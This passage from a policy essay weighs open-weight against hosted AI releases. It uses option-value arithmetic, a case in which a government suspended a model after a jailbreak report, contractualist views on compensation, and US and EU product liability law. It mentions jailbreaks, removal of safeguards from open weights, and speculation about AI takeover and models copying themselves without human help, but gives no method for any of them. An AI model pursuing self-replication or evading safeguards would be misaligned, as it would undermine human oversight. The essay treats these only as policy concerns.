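For a hosted release, the rival views disagree mostly about whether the developer should have launched the model. Once investigators have identified the ten people whom criminals will ruin, an ex ante contractualist who applies the decomposition test to each step will tell the developer to protect them or withdraw the model. An ex post contractualist will agree, but may also think the developer should never have launched it.

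Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot undo the release, so it must meet any demand for continued acceptability at launch or not at all. On one reading, the demand then adds nothing. The decomposition test would apply only to publishing the weights, and the release would pass as long as everyone's prospects looked good that day. A developer could then escape a strict rule by making its release irreversible. On another reading, nobody could ever satisfy the demand, because it would forbid a release whenever some conceivable evidence might later count against the release.

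It is more reasonable to treat the loss of control as part of what the developer does to people on launch day. In the example of the million users, each faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing something worth 10,000, so each has a complaint worth 0.1. Suppose investigators have an even chance of identifying the ten victims in time. With a hosted release, the developer could then protect them, so each user's complaint would be only 0.05. Publishing the weights adds the other 0.05. An ex ante contractualist will think that increase is small enough to accept if anyone gains noticeably more from having the weights than from using the model online. An ex post contractualist will point to the even chance that ten people lose 10,000 each when the developer could have saved them. So with open weights the two disagree sharply at launch, and by the time investigators identify the victims, the developer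 has nothing left to decide about the release.

### Smaller acts after the weights are out

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the EU's Code of Practice recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The Code encourages developers of these models to focus on putting safeguards in place before release, documenting the model clearly, and telling the people who build on it about its risks.

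Such warnings help users who mean well. Özcan and her colleagues cite research in which people accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, or training it further for their own purposes. But warnings don't stop people who remove the safeguards deliberately. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same three researchers, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its safeguards already existed by late 2025.

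A developer can do more by helping those who can stop criminals from harming victims. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists banks that block suspicious payments, social media platforms that moderate content and suppliers that control dangerous materials. In the running example, the developer knows best what its model's fraudulent messages look like, and could give banks thousands of them to train their filters on. For biological weapons, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025) that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. He doesn't expect screening to be enough once models can help with advanced weapons research. Filters and screening also take time to set up, so a developer that offers help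 only after people have been harmed has missed the best time to offer it.

The developer also decides whether to release a successor. If last year's dangerous model is still circulating, a slightly better one adds only a little to what criminals can already do. Judging the successor by marginal risk can therefore make it look safer because of the developer's first mistake. The calculation may be correct for each release on its own. But if the developer uses it every year, each release will pass, and the long series of small steps that OpenAI worries about will have happened within a single company.

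### What it is worth to be able to stop

Economists studying dams and forests worked out how to value keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper from the same year, considered land that people could develop now or later but could not restore afterward.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. A government that leaves the forest standing for now can later preserve it or clear it for farming. Preserving it is worth 320 if the information proves valuable and 60 if not, while clearing it is worth 140 in both cases. A government that waits to find out can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. If it commits in advance, it either risks getting only 60 by preserving the forest or gives up the chance of 320 by clearing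 it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *a* and *b* are the values of the two later choices, the *option value* is

E[max(*a*, *b*)] − max(E[*a*], E[*b*]),

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is for someone who learns the facts and then chooses, and the second is for someone who has to choose on averages. The difference is never negative, because anyone who learns something can ignore it. Nor does it depend on disliking risk.

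In the running example, suppose the chance that the model is high-risk is 5% rather than 2%, and that people will want to use it for two years. A low-risk model is still worth +9 a year and a high-risk one −190, so a year's availability has an expected value of −0.95, as before.

If the developer publishes the weights, the model will be available for both years whatever anyone learns, and the release is worth

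2 × (−0.95) = −1.90.

Now suppose the developer hosts the model and will withdraw it after a year if a serious misuse report arrives. A report has a 5% chance if the model is low-risk and a 60% chance if it is high-risk. That leaves four possibilities:

| What happens in the first year | Chance | Second year with open weights | Second year if hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, no report | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | +9 | +9 |
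| Low-risk, report | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | +9 | 0 |
| High-risk, no report | 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% | −190 | −190 |
| High-risk, report | 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% | −190 | 0 |

The first year is worth −0.95 either way. The hosted model's second year is worth

0.9025 × 9 + 0.02 × (−190) = 8.12 − 3.80 = +4.32,

so the whole release is worth

−0.95 + 4.32 = +3.37.

The model is worth releasing only if the developer can withdraw it later, even though its chance of being dangerous is the same either way. Being able to withdraw it leads the developer to pull a good model in 4.75% of cases, but that loss is small compared with the harm avoided by preventing a disastrous second year in 3% of cases.

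Hosting is better by 5.27. Being able to stop after one losing year accounts for 0.95 of this, and the developer could do that without learning anything. The other 4.32 is the option value in Fisher's formula. Without new information, the better choice for the second year would be to withdraw the model, for a value of 0. The information raises the second year's value to 4.32.

Publishing weights can still be the better choice. At the original 2% chance of high risk, two years of open weights are worth 2 × 5.02 = 10.04, and a hosted release that ends if a report arrives is worth 5.02 + 6.86 = 11.88. If open weights brought one extra unit of benefit a year, they would be worth more than the hosted release, at 12.04. With a 5% chance of high risk, the same extra benefit would bring the open release only to +0.10, far below the hosted release's +3.37. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make the same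 point about land in *Quasi-Option Value*. Irreversibility counts against developing land, but it has to be weighed against everything else, and sometimes it is best to develop at once.

In the example, an open-weight release breaks even when the chance of high risk is about 4.5%, and a hosted release when it is about 6.2%, so the standard of proof is modestly higher for the open-weight release. This gap would disappear if misuse reports were no more likely with a high-risk model than with a low-risk one, because the developer would learn nothing that could change its decision.

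The developer could also wait a year before release. Whether this helps depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish *independent learning*, in which people can find out what they need without going ahead, from *dependent learning*, in which they can find out only by going ahead. If the developer could learn as much from a year of research as from a year of use, waiting would be worth 4.32 at a 5% chance of high risk, which is more than launching immediately. At a 2% chance, waiting would be worth 6.86, but the developer would be wasting a year of beneficial use.

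Fisher and Hanemann think that information about environmental damage usually comes from research. Evidence of misuse is more like their example of undersea oil, where someone has to drill to find out what is there. They add that the amount of development matters, since a few exploratory wells may reveal as much as a whole oil field. A hosted release can serve as the exploratory well. The developer could host the model for a year and publish the weights only if that year goes well. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in roughly that order.

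But being able to withdraw a model can matter less than judging its dangers correctly. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, in the running example, if a high-risk model did 400 units of harm a year instead of 200, the value of the hosted release would fall from +3.37 to about −10.6, even though the developer could still withdraw it.

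### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most prominent case of a hosted model going offline after launch began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, which was for general use, and went only to a small number of trusted organisations. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the US government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

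Two days later, officials heard that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with the White House about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

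On Friday 12 June the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the models down, and gave it 90 minutes. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbade access by any foreign national anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. He cited fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

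The administration and Anthropic disagreed about nearly everything else. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a one o'clock call with a deadline but no details of the threat. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and called the order a last resort. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were inevitable. It said that if regulators recalled any company's model over one such jailbreak, this would "essentially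 halt all new model deployments."

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong people and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed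 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Critics objected mainly to how officials had reached the decision. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, says that the order followed a tip from another company to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests, rather than any systematic evaluation or finding that Fable was riskier than other models. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, complains that the government disabled a model it had reviewed before launch, and that this mostly hurt people defending computer systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. A source familiar with officials' thinking blamed Anthropic, telling Axios that the government would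 not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

If Anthropic was right about the report, it was weak evidence of danger. Narrow jailbreaks exist for nearly every model, so a report of one does little to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Fable had shown how to exploit only one of those flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, also examined the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

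Officials didn't have these results on 12 June, and it would be unfair to judge them by later evidence when developers can ask not to be judged that way. A short pause can also be reasonable on fairly thin evidence. In the running example, taking a model down for 19 days would forgo about 0.5 units if the model is low-risk and prevent a net loss of about 9.9 if it is high-risk, so the pause would be worthwhile if the chance of high risk were above 4.5%. The stronger criticism is that officials could have asked for the comparison with other models before sending the letter, or at least while the models were offline for a day or two. By Saturday, Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, had told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents.

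Being able to withdraw a model is valuable only if people use the ability well. Suppose the chance of high risk is 2%, and someone withdraws the model for good after any report of a kind that has a 50% chance with a low-risk model and a 60% chance with a high-risk one. The second year is then worth

0.98 × 0.5 × 9 + 0.02 × 0.4 × (−190) = 4.41 − 1.52 = +2.89,

compared with +5.02 if the developer had ignored such reports. Sexton's recommendation that decisions to block a model should have time limits, and be reversible as far as possible, would reduce this cost. The order against Fable had no end date, but the government did reverse it within three weeks.

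### How much proof an open release needs

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, no letter could have recalled them on the 12th. That is a reason to be more careful with open weights, but it is also what many people like about them. Some European politicians called Washington's power over Fable a "kill switch". A hospital or a small business with its own copy of a model doesn't need to worry that a government or a supplier will turn it off.

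Özcan and her colleagues think an open release needs more proof because it has "no undo button". They propose tiers in which developers would have to meet stricter conditions before releasing more capable models, and would publish weights only with credible evidence that they could control the risks. They argue that licences are not enough, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

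AI Frontiers' article starts from the opposite presumption. It concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw, but would permit them unless evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence shows an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by cheaper means. Without this presumption, it says, workers and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies. If necessary, it would accept a rule that developers obtain outside evaluations and document their decision before releasing their most capable models. So both sides can support testing before an open release, but they disagree about what to do when the results are unclear.

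Arrow and Fisher's argument gives some support to caution in that case, because keeping a choice open is valuable when people expect their uncertainty to resolve. A developer that withholds a model's weights today can publish them next year. But the argument works only if someone will learn something in the meantime, and the delay itself can do harm. If a doctor in a remote clinic could have used an open model to diagnose a patient who dies this year, publishing it next year won't help that patient. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, favour keeping governments' options open but reject any rule that forbids a technology until someone proves it safe, because such a rule ignores the harm that the restriction may do.

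Another common reply is that someone else will release a similar model anyway. This is often true, and it lowers the stakes, but it doesn't make a bad release good. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in liberal democracies would reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would continue the research. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety evaluations. If a rival will publish an equivalent in three months, the developer's release adds benefits and harms for only those three months. At a 5% chance of high risk, it is then worth about −0.24, compared with −0.95 over a year. Those three months may also be when banks and software companies most need time to prepare.

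The reply that openness helps defence is harder to assess. AI Frontiers' article points out that outsiders can look for hidden faults in a model they can download, and that its users needn't send confidential data to the developer. Greenblatt makes a bolder argument. In mid-2025, he estimated that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. He still thought the benefits were probably greater, because such models would help researchers outside the large companies make AI safer and would alert the public to what AI can do. Both effects might reduce the risk of AI taking control from humans, which worried him far more than biological weapons did. But he was not willing to campaign for such releases, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an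 uncertain gain.

Ex ante contractualists could accept this trade. If 100,000 of the world's eight billion people die each year, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 80,000, and Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people. If open models reduced that figure by even a hundredth of a percentage point, most people's prospects would improve. An ex post contractualist would have to compare people who die in a pandemic with people who die in a takeover. Their complaints are equally strong, so the result would depend heavily on how likely each group is to exist.

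The argument is weakest on the size of the benefit. A reader replied to Greenblatt that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which are less dangerous to publish. Greenblatt agreed that the size of the benefit was quite uncertain. He also thought that open weights would probably become harmful overall once models could considerably speed up AI research, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

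The abilities of Mythos make the choice more pressing than it was in 2025. Fable was fit for general use because of filters and monitoring that run on Anthropic's computers, and anyone with the weights could run the model without them. Publishing Fable's weights would therefore have given everyone something close to Mythos. A year of hosted use without incident is also weaker evidence about the safety of an open release than the two-year example assumes, because the safeguards restricted most users during that year. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI addressed this problem by training the model to perform malicious tasks and measuring how well it did. A developer that hosts a model before publishing it would need to do the same, and repeat the test shortly before publication with the tools criminals have by then.

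## What is owed to people harmed by a release that was justified

Even a developer that keeps testing until the day of release will sometimes release a model that seriously harms people. If the release was permissible, those people can't complain that the developer should have held the model back. They may still have a claim to help or money, just as a cabin's owner has a claim against a hiker who burned the cabin's furniture to stay alive. But the hiker knowingly burned one person's furniture, whereas a developer exposes millions of strangers to small risks. Contractualists disagree about what is owed to the few people whom such risks end up harming.

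### A cent each, or ten people's savings

Endörfer uses an example from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. Ten million people live under such paths, and each has a one in a million chance of being hit by debris from a plane during their lifetime. One day debris hits Jeb, and he loses his left arm.

Kumar, who takes the ex ante view, thinks air travel is justifiable to people like Jeb if airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. Compensation in this broad sense doesn't imply that anyone wronged Jeb. Ex ante contractualists can explain why he should be compensated, since his prospects are better if airlines promise to pay for injuries.

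Endörfer's objection concerns the form of the payment. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for losing an arm. Airlines could pay that sum to each injured person, or they could pay everyone under a flight path

$500,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.50

and give the injured nothing more. Beforehand, the two offers are worth the same to anyone who is neutral about risk. If the airlines raise the smaller payment to $1, everyone under the flight paths has better prospects with it, so nobody can reject it from the ex ante standpoint. Yet it would be callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already had his dollar.

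The sums are even smaller for the developer that expects ten frauds among 50 million people. If each victim loses $50,000, each resident's one in five million risk amounts to an expected loss of one cent. The ex ante view seems to imply that the developer could give every resident two cents at launch and owe the ten victims nothing.

Kumar points out that people also have a general duty to help others in serious trouble when this takes little sacrifice. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only a bandage and a ride to hospital, Jeb is still far worse off than he needed to be. If it is as generous as the $500,000, ex post contractualists can appeal to it too and permit air travel, so the ex ante view loses its advantage of forbidding less. It would keep some of that advantage, though. No payment makes up for death, so the two sides would still disagree about Frick's vaccines.

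Defenders of the ex ante view can also say that people dread ending up like Jeb, or simply dislike risk, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than the average claim. Endörfer responds that a larger payment in advance would make up for this, and gives $10,000 as an example. The response looks weak at that price, because paying ten million people $10,000 each would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of 100 million passengers. The passengers could reasonably refuse, since compensating the ten expected victims afterward would cost them only five cents each. But people facing a one in a million risk would probably accept much less. If $3 were enough, each passenger would pay 30 cents instead of five. Contractualists can't object that the total would be six times as high, because they don't add up small burdens.

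Offering both the 50 cents and the $500,000 does not help either. Everyone would again have better prospects if they took slightly more than $1 in advance and gave up the larger payment.

Defenders of the ex ante view can give a better reply using Frick's decomposition test. Once the debris has fallen, refusing to pay Jeb is a separate action, which must be justifiable to him at that point. Refusing would leave him $500,000 worse off to save each passenger a few cents, so it fails the test, even if everyone preferred the dollar beforehand. But this doesn't explain why the passengers in particular should pay. Jeb would have just as strong a complaint against people who refused to help him after lightning took his arm. Likewise, a developer could agree that somebody should repay the fraud victims but deny that it should be the developer. An ex ante contractualist needs a further principle,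 perhaps that those who benefit from a risk should cover the losses it causes.

Ex post contractualists can explain compensation more easily, and compensation makes their view less strict. If the ten fraud victims are certain to get everything back, the users have the strongest remaining complaint, and the release that this view forbade becomes permissible. Five cents from each of ten million users would repay all ten victims. Full compensation might cost more, because Robert Nozick defines it as leaving people no worse off than if the act had never happened, and a fraud victim may have lost a house or spent months in distress.

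Offering compensation doesn't always justify putting someone at risk. Endörfer imagines someone who aims a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and offers to pay for the damage. The stranger can object to this treatment however large the payment. Endörfer also accepts that the ex post view still forbids a release that is almost certain to kill someone, unless more people would suffer something comparable without it.

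### "You could easily have won"

Victims may also want to know why they suffered rather than somebody else. *Good Reasons for Losers*, by the political theorist Kai Spiekermann, argues that people who lose out through chance deserve a reason they can accept, ideally including a true statement that they could easily have won.

Suppose two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided. An official could toss a coin, or could look up the numbers the two drew 25 years ago in a lottery for university places, which some Dutch degree programmes used to hold, and favour the lower number. As far as anyone knows, each person has a 50% chance either way. The loser of the coin toss nearly won. But if the person who lost because of the old lottery had drawn a lower number, they would have studied in a different city, made different friends and become a rather different person. They can't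 take much comfort in the thought that someone like that would have won.

Spiekermann asks whether the same person who lost a lottery could have won it, whether a small change would have been enough, and whether they would still closely resemble their present self if they had won. A fair lottery should meet these conditions equally well for everyone in it.

Frick thinks it makes no difference whether a vaccine fails at random or because of genes that nobody has time to test for. Spiekermann disagrees, and changes the example so that the unlucky children survive in chronic pain and can ask why. Doctors can truthfully tell a child harmed by a random complication that things could easily have gone the other way. They can't say this to a child harmed because of their genes, who would have had to be somebody else to avoid the harm.

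The conclusion is close to Steuwer's distinction between doomed and luckless victims, but it still works if earlier events determine everything that happens, because Spiekermann measures chance by the best evidence that people could possibly obtain. Nobody could predict a properly tossed coin, so the person who loses the toss could easily have won, even if the laws of physics had already determined the result.

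A developer could tell someone whose phone number a swindler's program picked at random that they could easily have escaped. It could say much less to someone whom criminals chose because of early dementia, since that person would have needed to be healthier to escape. Even in the random case, the explanation doesn't replace payment. The loser of the coin toss went without so that someone with an equal claim could benefit, whereas the fraud victim lost everything and other people gained a convenience. Spiekermann doesn't think losing gives people a veto, and treats "you could easily have won" as only one mark of a good reason.

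### Fault, defects and warnings after a sale

Tort law decides when people must pay for harm they cause outside a contract. Under *fault-based liability*, victims must show that the defendant was careless, for example by failing Hand's test. Under *strict liability*, the defendant must pay even if they were careful. Strict liability is closer to giving Jeb $500,000 than to asking whether anyone should have grounded the planes.

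Product liability is called strict, but victims must still show that the product was defective. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, *Torts Third*, an influential summary of American product law, lists three kinds of defect: manufacturing errors, bad designs, and inadequate instructions or warnings. Courts usually judge a design by asking what a reasonable manufacturer would have done. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* concludes that negligence principles now control claims about designs and warnings in Minnesota. Where courts reason this way, people harmed by a carefully designed and justified release may get nothing.

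It isn't settled in American law whether an AI model is a product. Berbari and Laws explain that courts have traditionally treated software as a service or as information. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) report that in *Garcia*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court allowed product liability claims against the chatbot Character.AI insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

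American law has separate rules for what sellers learn later. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. This requires four things:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. It can identify people to warn, and can assume they don't know about the risk.
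3. It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied these conditions to the claim of a man who was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in such a fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of the cars. Textron didn't add one until 2008. The court let the claim go to trial.

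A company's duty to act on evidence that emerges after a sale can arise whether or not the product was defective when sold. So a court can find that a company failed in this duty without finding fault with the original sale. The insurer Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* adds that a later warning doesn't excuse a company for having sold a defective product.

An AI developer that discovers a new fraud technique could meet the four conditions most easily by warning banks, which wouldn't tell swindlers anything they don't already know. But section 10 covers only harm to people or property, which may not include money that someone sends to a swindler.

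The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11, sellers are liable for failing to recall a product only if they act unreasonably after the government orders a recall or they volunteer to carry one out. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog that sides with manufacturers, collects decisions about the law of more than 30 states, nearly all rejecting any broader duty. Courts usually reason that recalls are expensive and that government agencies can weigh their effects better than juries. New York's highest court refused to create a duty to recall a lift truck partly because the claimant's reasons for recalling it were the same as the reasons for never selling it.

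These arguments apply better to lift trucks than to hosted models. A developer can switch off a hosted model without tracking down millions of customers. The developer also supplies the model again each time it answers a request, so victims could perhaps sue the developer for carelessly supplying it after a warning, without relying on any duty to recall.

### Software under the new European rules

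The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) explicitly treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. Its preamble calls no-fault liability the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The final text, which Lexaris reproduces, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, but an update that substantially modifies an old model may make it count as a new product.

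A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For most products, courts consider the date on which the product went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, the relevant date under Article 7 is when the product leaves its control. A hosted model hasn't left the developer's control, so a court could presumably judge it by the safety people were entitled to expect when the harm occurred.

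Article 11 gives a manufacturer a defence if it proves that nobody could have found the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever its own staff knew. The article refers to knowledge at launch *or* during the period of control. This could be read as letting the manufacturer choose between them, but the preamble's main explanation of the defence mentions only the period of control. A developer still running a model therefore probably can't rely on the defect having been undiscoverable at launch. Individual EU countries may also remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

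Suppose that in January 2027 a company launches a hosted assistant that tidies the files on people's home computers. In March, it wipes Anna's files, and she pays a specialist €2,000 to recover them. In June, researchers publish the first method that could have revealed the fault. In September, the same fault wipes Marek's files.

Destruction of personal data counts as damage, as does the cost of recovering it. If a court finds the assistant defective, Marek should win, because the fault was discoverable in September and the company still controlled the software. The company also can't avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the fault after launch, since it supplied the update.

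Anna's claim is harder. The defence isn't expressly limited to what was discoverable before the damage, and March and June fall within the same period of control, so she could argue that the June discovery defeats it. The company would reply that making it pay for missing what nobody could have found at the time is perverse. If courts side with Anna, later evidence will decide who pays for earlier harm, but it won't show that the launch was careless, because her claim doesn't depend on fault.

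Now suppose the company publishes the assistant's weights and code, and Anna runs it herself. The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if the supplier develops or provides it outside the course of a commercial activity. A university group sharing its research would probably be exempt. A company would not be exempt if it charged for the software, or if it took users' personal data in exchange and used it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives the software away may still be supplying it commercially, for example to attract customers to a paid service. If another company builds an exempt model into a product it sells, that company is liable for the model's defects, not the original developers.

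If the exemption doesn't apply, the company may still legally control the software after publication, even though it can't recall it. The Directive's definition of control includes being able to supply updates, and the company can still upload a corrected version. The date for judging the software may therefore be later than the publication date. If the company publishes a fix in July and Marek carelessly ignores it, a court may reduce his compensation or refuse it.

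### When a criminal does the harm

The assistant hurt Anna by malfunctioning, whereas a model that helps a swindler may be doing exactly what its user asked. The Directive also doesn't cover pure economic loss, which probably includes savings sent to a swindler, so the victims in the running example would have to rely on national law.

If criminals instead used the model to write a program that wiped home computers, the damage would count. Under Article 13, the developer couldn't reduce its liability on the ground that a third party also caused the damage. But the victims would first have to prove that the model was defective. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, and the preamble's examples are misuse by children and inattentive machine operators. It also refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which doesn't describe writing malware.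 The victims would do better to argue that the model's safeguards were weaker than people are entitled to expect.

A criminal may also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. However, where product safety law sets no threshold for what counts as substantial, a modification qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. A developer that carefully studied how people might remove its safeguards could therefore find it harder to shift responsibility to someone who removed them.

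In fault-based claims, developers can argue that a criminal's act breaks the chain of causation. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the American rule that a criminal act doesn't break the chain if it is within the scope of the risk the defendant created. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow the defence only when users get past safeguards by sophisticated means, because otherwise developers could neglect safety and then blame their users. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't help the victims of a justified release, since the developer wasn't careless.

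There are good reasons to make developers pay anyway. Swindlers often disappear or have no money, and the developer profits from the model and can improve its safeguards. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* offers a legal basis for this, which is that a filter has malfunctioned if it lets through harmful content the developer intended it to stop. Every successful jailbreak would then be a malfunction, however much care the developer took. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding precedent from nuclear power, where operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate.

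The case against concerns what developers would do in response. Suppose the developer earns 3 of the 10 units of benefit that its model produces each year, and users and others get the remaining 7. The developer's expected result depends on the liability rule:

| Rule | 2% chance of high risk (release worth +5.02 overall) | 5% chance of high risk (release worth −0.95 overall) |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for misuse | +3, so it releases | +3, so it releases |
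| Liability only for careless releases | +3, so it releases | −7.95, so it withholds |
| Strict liability for all misuse | −1.98, so it withholds | −7.95, so it withholds |

Only the fault-based rule leads to the better decision in both cases, if courts can estimate the risks. Strict liability blocks a worthwhile release because the developer pays for all the harm but receives less than a third of the benefit. The developer could raise its prices to cover the difference, but not if competitors with similar models don't face the same liability.

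Estimating and dividing responsibility is difficult too. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that without a way to divide fault among the parties, either victims go uncompensated or developers face highly unpredictable claims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over users' misuse, but leave them liable for harm from their own use of their models. That would make developers' costs predictable, but people defrauded by a user would bear the whole loss.

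The fault-based rule has the same drawback. At a 2% chance of high risk, it leaves victims with 4.98 units of expected harm from a release that everyone else has reason to welcome. A compensation fund could pay them without asking who was at fault or which of several models the criminals used. Some EU countries already run schemes for people harmed by medicines that weren't defective. An AI fund could charge developers according to how risky their models are, so they would still have a reason to improve their safeguards. Developers could pass the cost on to users, who receive much of the benefit.

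Collecting the money from developers of open-weight models would be harder, because they may have no paying users and, as Tse and colleagues note, can no longer trace how people use the weights. The fund would have to charge them when they publish the weights, before anyone knows how much harm the model will do, or charge the companies that sell services built on it.
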